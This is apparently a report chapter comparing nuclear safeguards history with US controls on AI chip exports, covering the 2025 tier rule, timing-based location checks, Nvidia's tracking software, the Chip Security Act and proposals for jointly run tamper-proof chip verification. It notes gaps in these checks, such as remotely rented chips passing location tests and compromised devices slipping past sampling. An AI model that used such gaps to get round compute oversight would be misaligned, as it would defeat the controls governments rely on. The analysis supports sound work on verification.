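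Watching another team's inspection works well for catching an operator who cheats. It works less well if the government itself is diverting material, because the observed inspectors work for that government. Japan's inspectors answered to one government, whereas Euratom's answered to several, some of them wary of one another. The Agency could partly protect itself by taking duplicate samples, checking the instruments and making independent measurements. India's self-inspection at CIRUS was a much weaker check.

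The agreement limited how much time the Agency could spend at each plant. A reactor could receive at most 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For plants that handled plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, the limit was 30 × √*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, measured in kilograms for plutonium. A plant that processed 400 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one four times as large could receive only twice as many. Smaller plants of this type had a ceiling of 450 days. Under the protocol, the two sides agreed on a lower working figure for each plant if Japan's own inspections justified it.

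Commercial secrets got more protection than in 1963. Japan could keep sensitive designs on its own premises and let the Agency examine them there. It could also ask the Agency to treat a sensitive step in a process as a separate area, so that inspectors could measure what went in and came out without studying the step itself. In other respects the rules were stricter. Inspectors could come to a plutonium plant on 24 hours' notice instead of a week's, and could make some routine visits without notice.

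### What the concessions changed

The Agency used the same model for other countries, so the limits that guarded against industrial espionage also made it easier for a government to hide a weapons programme. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a large nuclear weapons programme that inspectors had missed. Fischer considers two of the limits crucial: inspectors looked only at declared plants, and normally only at the strategic points inside them. The Agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but under an agreement like Japan's it had to consult the government first and get its consent to the extra access. If the government refused, the dispute could go to arbitration, though the Board could demand urgent action.

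The American and British offers took much longer to carry out than Japan's obligations. Britain finished negotiating its agreement with the IAEA and Euratom in June 1976, according to Hansard (1976). The IAEA's Board approved the American agreement that September, but Carter did not send it to the Senate until February 1978, two months after Japan's had taken effect. He reminded the senators that the United States was "not obligated" to accept safeguards.

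All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed agreements of this kind, but the Agency has made little use of them. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, gives cost as the main reason. The Agency learns almost nothing about proliferation by checking one more civil reactor in a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it calculated that covering every civil activity in the five states would cost more than twice its yearly safeguards budget. It generally added inspections there only for a specific benefit or if a member state paid. Some inspections followed from contracts. For example, the Agency inspected plutonium in France and Britain because reprocessing customers had asked for this.

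The offers therefore did more to get the treaty accepted than to equalise inspection. A Japanese company received regular visits, while its American competitor only had to be ready for visits that would probably never come. The offers still gave some reassurance about commercial secrets, since the American company could not know in advance that the Agency would not inspect it. They did much less about the burden of keeping records and receiving inspectors. The treaty also did not end Japan's dependence on its suppliers. Akiyama notes that the United States kept controls over reprocessing, enrichment and onward transfers in its bilateral agreements.

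Complaints about unequal safeguards continued. In 2010 the treaty's members called by consensus for wider safeguards on civil plants in the five nuclear-weapon states, but only under the voluntary agreements and as far as the Agency's resources allowed. At a Board meeting in June 2013, one governor again asked the five to open more of their plants to safeguards, especially those for enrichment and reprocessing. Hibbs doubted that opening more plants would win much support for other non-proliferation measures, because most states without nuclear weapons cared more about whether the five would disarm.

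## Objections to US chip tiers and location checks since 2025

In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many AI chips most countries could buy, and some of the complaints that followed resembled those heard in Vienna in 1960 about nuclear inspections. Most of the complaints are about *export limits*, the rules on how many chips a country may buy and who may use them. Far fewer are about a *chip check*, any procedure a government or vendor uses to verify where an exported AI chip is or how it is used. Changing the inspector might satisfy a country that objects to checks, but it would not help a country that only wants more chips.

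Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Developers need many thousands of them to train a leading AI model. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules and grants the licences.

### The tier rule of January 2025

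The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, such as Japan, could buy chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost no advanced chips. The middle group was about 120 others, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. By default, each country in this group could buy up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

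A company could get around the ceiling by qualifying as a "verified end user". Companies from top-tier countries could qualify for their data centres worldwide, but could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country. Companies from middle-tier countries had to qualify country by country and faced tighter limits. BIS's existing regulations for this status also required verified end users to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The rule therefore offered middle-tier buyers more chips if they accepted something close to bilateral safeguards. The public argument was almost entirely about the ceilings and the tiers.

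The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement, two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some member states. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally placed in the middle group, protested separately.

These objections were about discrimination. The Europeans minded that Washington's export limit ranked some buyers above others, as Japan had minded when the Euratom countries kept their own inspectors. India had complained in 1960 that suppliers escaped the controls they imposed on buyers, but the Europeans did not ask for limits on American data centres. The Commission also had a practical reason to complain, since the rule treated parts of the EU's single market differently.

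Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", and it had an ally in the new administration. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Its main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

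American officials thus cited a recipient grievance as a reason for dropping a control. The Smyth committee did not go that far in 1962, when it mentioned paternalism mainly in connection with aid. It is hard to know how much the grievance mattered. A new administration rarely needs much persuading to repeal a rule issued in its predecessor's last week, and the chip companies had lobbied hard. President Trump was also visiting the Gulf the week the rule was dropped, to announce large chip deals that the ceilings would have complicated.

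### What buyers agreed to instead

After the withdrawal, the United States went back to negotiating with one buyer at a time, usually on terms that included some promise about security. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to guard against diversion of the chips. In November 2025 the Department of Commerce approved the sale of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not describe these requirements, so it is unclear whether American officials can visit the data centres.

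The European Union made a similar bargain. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with US ones, to stop the technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to ease exports once these requirements were in place. The statement was a non-binding declaration of intent, but the Commission had evidently found it easier to accept shared security rules than a place in the second tier.

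India, the loudest critic of nuclear safeguards, has been much quieter about chips. It was in the middle group in January 2025. A month later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump promised a joint plan for building American-made AI infrastructure in India, and the Indian government has since concentrated on getting more hardware. Japan was in the top group, so it had little to object to as a buyer, but it has more at stake as a supplier. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as Tokyo Electron. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own export controls into line.

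None of these governments has made a public issue of inspection or reporting, but this is only weak evidence that they don't mind it. Demand for Nvidia's best chips has exceeded supply, and a government waiting for a licence has good reason not to quarrel with the agency that grants it. India in 1960, by contrast, could hope to buy a reactor from France or the Soviet Union. Hardly any buyers had also experienced a routine chip check by late 2026, just as few Japanese laboratories had received an American inspector when Japan signed its agreements in the 1950s.

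### How location verification works

*Location verification* checks whether a chip is in the country for which it was licensed. American officials want it because smuggling is common. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by a Georgetown University research centre, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

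The method that has received the most attention uses the time a message takes to travel:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and notes how long the reply took.
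4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step works because no signal can outrun light. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so only half of the total time counts towards the distance. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed in fibre, the distance *d* satisfies

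*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, *d* is at most 200 × 10 / 2, or 1,000 kilometres. Each additional millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that it is nearby, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly.

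If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. But it could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur (about 300 kilometres away) or Jakarta (about 900). To tell these apart, the operator needs faster replies or several landmarks, which place the chip in the area within range of all of them. The check can detect a chip that has left the region, but it cannot always confirm that the chip is in the right country. If a chip does not answer, someone has to find out whether it is switched off, disconnected or gone.

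This is a mild form of inspection. A signed reply identifies the chip, roughly as serial numbers identified fuel elements for American inspectors, but nobody has to enter the building. A timing check alone doesn't show what the chip is computing, so it poses little threat to commercial secrets. That also means it can't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay where they should be and pass the check.

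### China's summons over the H20

China made the clearest objection by any government to a chip check. It concerned the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to meet American limits on sales to China. The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. According to CPO Magazine, the administration relented in July after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied personally.

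On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip and to provide documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published its reply in English and Chinese.

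In that reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial answered Beijing, while "should not" was addressed to Washington, where some people wanted chips that the United States could disable remotely. Nvidia argued that any such control would be a permanent flaw for hackers to find. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government abandoned the chip after researchers found weaknesses and few customers bought it.

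China's complaint was a fairly strong sovereignty objection. A foreign power that could switch off chips in Chinese data centres would have a veto over what happened in them. Location verification alone would have given the United States very little, because the H20s were legally in China and a check would only have confirmed it. But a buyer cannot easily see what else a chip's firmware can do. If the chip responds to one kind of message from abroad, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's word that it ignores others. A state that received nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could at least send an escort to watch them.

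China had other reasons to attack the H20. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and in August officials discouraged them from ordering Nvidia's. A security scare helped with that whether or not anyone believed it, and the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. India's motives at CIRUS were mixed in much the same way, since its government had good arguments about equality but also wanted plutonium that no outsider controlled.

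### From optional software to a condition of sale

Nvidia's 2025 post allowed for tracking through optional software that the user manages, such as a service for finding a lost phone, which it distinguished from controls fixed in the hardware. Later that year the company introduced such software, called Fleet Intelligence, which lets data-centre operators monitor the condition of their GPUs and prove the chips' identity and location. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves.

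On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that buy GPUs and rent out the computing power) outside the United States. The records would support audits by BIS, and Nvidia staff would keep visiting customers after delivery to confirm that the chips were still there. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Huang was due before Congress the next day to answer questions about advanced chips reaching China. A foreign neocloud that declines to install the software cannot get the chips. Nvidia had already moved in this direction in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report described in Tom's Hardware's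 *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The requirement is open to the same discrimination objection first raised against nuclear inspections, because it binds foreign cloud providers but not their American competitors. Nvidia would presumably reply that a GPU in Texas needs no export licence. The data the software collects also raise a question of commercial secrecy that a simple timing check does not, because a monitoring service can show how heavily a company uses its machines and when they fail. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises German businesses that rent such chips on what to clarify about the service.

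Buyers' first reactions were practical. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a regional base in Malaysia. If promising to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software would help his customers get approval for their GPUs, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He sells Nvidia's products and would not want to offend the company, so his enthusiasm for its software should be discounted a little. But he was willing to criticise the American government in the same interview, and his complaint was about new licence rules, which he feared could end up "vilifying an entire region".

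### The Chip Security Act

Congress has meanwhile been considering a bill that would require chip checks regardless of what Nvidia prefers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, two days after the Department of Commerce announced the end of the tier rule. The timing suited the bill's supporters, who present checks as an alternative to broad limits.

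The bill has gone through several versions. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from July of that year, gives examples of acceptable methods:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, or from its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for, provided that the company keeps secure and continuous control of them
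- location checks by timed messages to a trusted landmark server

The text also lets the Secretary of Commerce accept other methods. Another version, from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), gives the secretary a year from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The technology must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. Licence holders would also have to notify the government if they learned of a problem such as diversion.

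A recipient could object to the first two methods for different reasons. On-site audits are the closest thing in the bill to nuclear inspection, and the clause does not specify the auditor, who could be an American official, an employee of the vendor or a hired accountant. The seriousness of any sovereignty objection would depend on that choice. The certificates are discriminatory on their face, although the drafters probably saw them, sensibly, as a convenience for firms that American courts can reach. An American company with a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, could vouch for its own chips, while a neighbouring Malaysian company with identical chips would have to accept an audit or install tracking.

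The bill's prominent critics so far have been American companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a different account from Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, first published by MIT Technology Review. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later the company made its own location software mandatory for a whole class of customers, so the claim that tracking might be infeasible now looks weak.

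The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, supports location checks and argues that timed messages protect privacy and do not allow government surveillance. It also argues that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went, so that foreign customers would buy American chips instead of Chinese ones. The privacy claim holds for a bare timing check, but less well for software that also reports on the servers. The export claim is plausible, and Rudometkin's attitude gives it some support, but it depends on Washington relaxing its limits once checks are in place, which the bill's passages on verification do not require.

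The bill gained speed after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, on 26 March 2026. *Chip Security Act*, on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, lists the result as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Either way, there was no organised opposition on the committee. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Banks, said the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence act.

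On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final defence act. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The version going forward would have the Department of Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

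### Licences for five countries

BIS returned to country lists a year and a half after the tiers ended. It filed a new rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. India is not on the list. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.

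The rule also covers remote use, which location checks cannot detect. An overseas data centre needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 counts for nearly 16,000 points, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

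Identifying who uses the chips requires information about customers. According to the same article, which follows a report in The Information, Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any GPUs. This vendor-run check on use touches commercial secrets much more directly than a signed message does. A neocloud has to show its order book to a supplier that also sells to its rivals and decides which of them gets scarce chips first. The AEC's old argument that a reactor sold abroad has no secrets left doesn't apply here, because a neocloud doesn't sell its customer list.

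The reported complaints, though, are mostly about lost business. Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". This complaint is about an export limit, even though a private company set it.

Malaysia stands to lose the most, and its government has been the most vocal. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but projects counting on demand from Chinese AI firms are now at risk (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Even before BIS filed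 its rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled.

Malaysia has cooperated on checks. In July 2025 it began requiring anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. In November 2026 it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia was also investigating allegations that companies had re-exported chips, and that it had asked Washington how the licences would work and what data centres could offer to third parties. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the new rule.

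On 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said that Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions but also had to consider the role of American companies in its semiconductor industry.

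Anwar objected on grounds of sovereignty. If a data centre in Johor needs permission from Washington before it can rent much computing power to a Chinese firm, the United States has a veto over business inside Malaysia, whoever owns the building. But he was objecting to the limit on rentals, and his government was already helping to look for smuggled chips. Malaysia could also have made a strong case that the rules discriminate, because an American company can bring chips into the country without the licence that a Malaysian one needs, and the Super Micro indictment suggests that being based in America does not rule out smuggling. Anwar instead accepted the rule for American firms. Malaysia wants those firms to keep investing, so it has little reason to ask Washington to treat them more strictly.

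## Proposals for neutral or shared administration of chip checks

Almost all the checks on exported AI chips that are now in use or before Congress would put an American company or the US government in charge. Researchers have designed alternatives in which rival states share control. Most of these are meant for an agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI development, which is a harder problem than smuggling. A check that Beijing could accept in its own data centres would probably be acceptable in Malaysia too, but it would be an expensive way to confirm that a chip has not been moved.

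### Who could run a check

Whoever controls a chip's cryptographic keys controls most of what a check can do. A key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages so that a computer can tell who sent them.

- The *device key* signs the chip's replies to a location check.
- The *firmware key* approves the low-level software that runs the chip. A feature called secure boot blocks any firmware without the right signature.
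- A *licence key* exists only in some proposals. It signs temporary operating licences, and the chip stops or slows down when its licence runs out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, notes that the vendor normally approves the firmware. It suggests that it may be possible to give that power to another body by cancelling the vendor's key.

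The table shows a likely arrangement for each possible administrator, though designers could combine them in other ways. A government can always keep inspectors off its territory, so the fourth column mainly describes what happens if it does.

| Administrator | Keys | Data leaving the country | Refusing an inspection | Disabling a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | The vendor keeps them but must obey American law | Locations and audit records, sent to Washington | The recipient can refuse but may lose its export licences | Washington, if American law required operating licences |
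| Vendor | The vendor | Locations, plus whatever its software reports about the machines | The customer can refuse but may get no more chips | The vendor, if it built in operating licences |
| Recipient's own authority | The vendor keeps the firmware key; the authority could hold a licence key | A certificate or summary | There are no foreign inspectors to refuse, unless the agreement allows spot checks | The recipient's authority, if it held a licence key |
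| Supplier and recipient jointly | Both, so that neither can change the firmware alone | Results that both have agreed to release | Either can stop the check by withdrawing | One or both, depending on the signatures a licence needs |
| International body | The body, or several member states together | Results, sent to the body in confidence | The recipient could reject individual inspectors, as under IAEA rules | Several states together, or nobody |

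The vendor is the cheapest administrator because it already holds the firmware key and knows the hardware, but it also has the worst conflict of interest because catching a smuggler means losing a customer. Having the recipient's own authority run the checks avoids the sovereignty objection, but the supplier has to trust a government that may profit from the trade it is supposed to stop. India's self-inspection at CIRUS had the same weakness. Spot checks by the supplier would help, but they would bring back some of the foreign inspectors.

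Under joint control, if a chip needs a licence from both governments, either can disable it by refusing to sign. If a licence from either is enough, the chip keeps running until both refuse. Requiring both signatures on firmware prevents either government from adding a hidden function on its own, but also lets either block an urgent security fix.

### Hardware that rivals could trust

One of the most detailed proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could prove that the chip had stayed within agreed limits without revealing what it computed, or it could stop the chip from exceeding those limits.

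The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls its governance mechanisms "rough sketches", some of which may prove unfeasible or undesirable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers how to build the supervisor into new chips or add it to existing ones.

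No government would rely on a supervisory chip that a rival might have rigged. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the cheapest solution is to adapt an existing security chip, preferably an open-source one that anyone can examine. Even an open design can hide a weakness, and the paper cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. States could instead design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another.

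If the blocs couldn't cooperate that closely, each could build its own supervisor, and the chip would run only while the two supervisors agreed. A third country could then trust the chip unless it thought the blocs were colluding. But a fault in either supervisor would stop the chip, and a bloc could build one in on purpose.

The states would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing a representative of each major bloc there and taking a random sample of finished devices for close examination. If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of the devices and an attacker has tampered with *n* of them, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

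1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance for a batch of 100. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against the theft of a single AI model, which might require only one compromised device. The paper also proposes other protections, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that an attacker could not predictably buy the compromised ones.

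Later software needs similar protection. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each firmware update. Each update expires after, say, three months, which forces users to install the next one. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one, so no single state can hold up the system. This would not help if the United States and China were the only approvers, because neither would be a majority alone. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A state could then protect its own chips by continuing to sign for them.

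Baker and colleagues doubt that today's AI chips, or the next generation, are secure enough to check themselves. Vendors compete on speed, and security features often slow a chip down or delay its release. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections. If the chips were flawed, replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Another option is to use separate monitoring devices. Some would be taps that record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use or temperature. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design, examine the devices, and take some apart. The state under inspection could keep the devices off the internet so they could not send secrets abroad or receive a command to sabotage the data centre. The inspecting state could check them for tampering. However, a precise system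 might need a device for every chip, and the best taps would require vendors to redesign proprietary hardware.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a cluster of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. Everything that enters or leaves the cluster would be fingerprinted, meaning that a short code would be calculated from the data. The fingerprints would be raw evidence of what the cluster did, and other checks would have to establish whether that broke a rule. The method does not search for hidden data centres.

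### Limits on what a check reveals

Confidentiality matters most for checks on how chips are used, because the inspecting side may need to test a company's code, training data, or the model itself, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop.

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the two sides guard against each other. The inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the surrounding room, supervises the operators, and monitors everything that leaves. A company could load a whole model into the cluster for testing, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. This is stronger protection than the American promise that Japan relied on in 1958.

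The inspected state still takes a risk because it may not know what the tests contain. If a company knew the questions, it could prepare its model to pass them. Limiting the length of the answer reduces how much the inspectors can learn, whatever they ask.

The same paper describes a way for foreign inspectors to monitor chips without being able to disable them. A state would use a few of its own chips to license the rest, and the inspectors would monitor all communication with the licensing chips. They would see how many chips were running but could not refuse a licence. This would answer China's complaint about remote shutdown better than a vendor's assurance, since the state would not need a foreign signature to keep its chips running. The state would still have to store spare licensing chips somewhere secure, in case someone sabotaged the ones in use.

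Aarne and Petrie point out that under a system that only reports, users would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse an illegal demand. But a state that refused too often would probably lose the benefits of the agreement, and its rivals might treat a refusal as evidence of a violation.

### Checks that bind the supplier

Export checks apply to chips that leave the United States. An agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover American data centres, because most of the danger it addressed could come from them.

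Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Their agreement would therefore ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

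At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in the United States and China, as well as elsewhere. Scher and colleagues do not think remote checks are reliable enough yet, partly because an owner could decline to install the required firmware. Both countries would also be free to use their own intelligence services.

This meets much of the discrimination objection, since the two leading AI powers would accept the same inspections as everyone else. It does less to address objections about who makes the rules. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and other powerful states might join later. Brazil would have to admit inspectors under rules it had no vote on. The paper argues that a small council would be quicker and closer to the real distribution of power, which is probably true but unlikely to satisfy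 Brazil.

Most other proposals include inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and four include some form of kill switch. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, so it cannot show which of these measures governments would accept.

The two powers might still break such an agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which a state that defects first has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, and values victory at 1.5 times the present balance of power. They find that a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe is about enough to make both sides cooperate. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the present balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5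 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the risk of catastrophe. This falls below 1 once *c* passes 11 percent, so a government that put the risk at 2 percent would do better to race.

The same authors think that checks that only report would probably be more stable than chips that enforce the rules themselves. If one side left a reporting agreement, the other could respond at once. With enforcement built into the chips, a state that secretly bypassed it could race ahead while its rival's chips still obeyed the rules.

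*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that can sustain cooperation only while the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either gains. Halving the cost makes cooperation possible until nearly the 32nd month, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. An agreement is also harder to sustain when the country that is behind has more computing power. If it has as much as the leader, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a good reason to develop cheap checks before anyone needs them.

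There is some political interest. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI safety as a key result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but warns that worries about access and verification could easily disrupt them. Stan's (2026) *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* reports that the US and China had signed nothing by mid-September.

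Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop the tools through research that both trust. Such research would be a sensible place to start, since neither government is likely to accept a finished device from the other.

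### Whether an international body should take over

An international body would appeal to recipients mainly because it would not be selling chips. A Malaysian cloud company could show the body records of how customers used its machines without showing them to Nvidia or American officials. The body could also apply the same rules to chips from different countries, which will matter more if China becomes a large exporter. Its findings would be harder to dismiss as an excuse for American trade policy.

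Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that an international AI agency would need expertise, rigorous procedures and a highly international staff, so that almost everyone trusted it to stick to the facts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the agency could grow out of the AI summits and the network of government AI safety institutes, with trial inspections of data centres starting only in the fifth phase of the plan. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

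The most obvious difficulty is that no such body exists for chips. When Japan transferred American safeguards to the IAEA in 1963, the Agency had operated for six years and already had a set of rules. A chip agency would have to hire staff and agree on rules while vendors kept bringing out new hardware.

An inspection body would also depend on the firms it supervised. To recognise a hidden function in an Nvidia chip, inspectors would need much of Nvidia's knowledge of how the chip works. They could hire former Nvidia engineers or ask the company for its designs, but they would then hold secrets of great value to its competitors. China and Nvidia would each worry that the inspectors were too close to the other.

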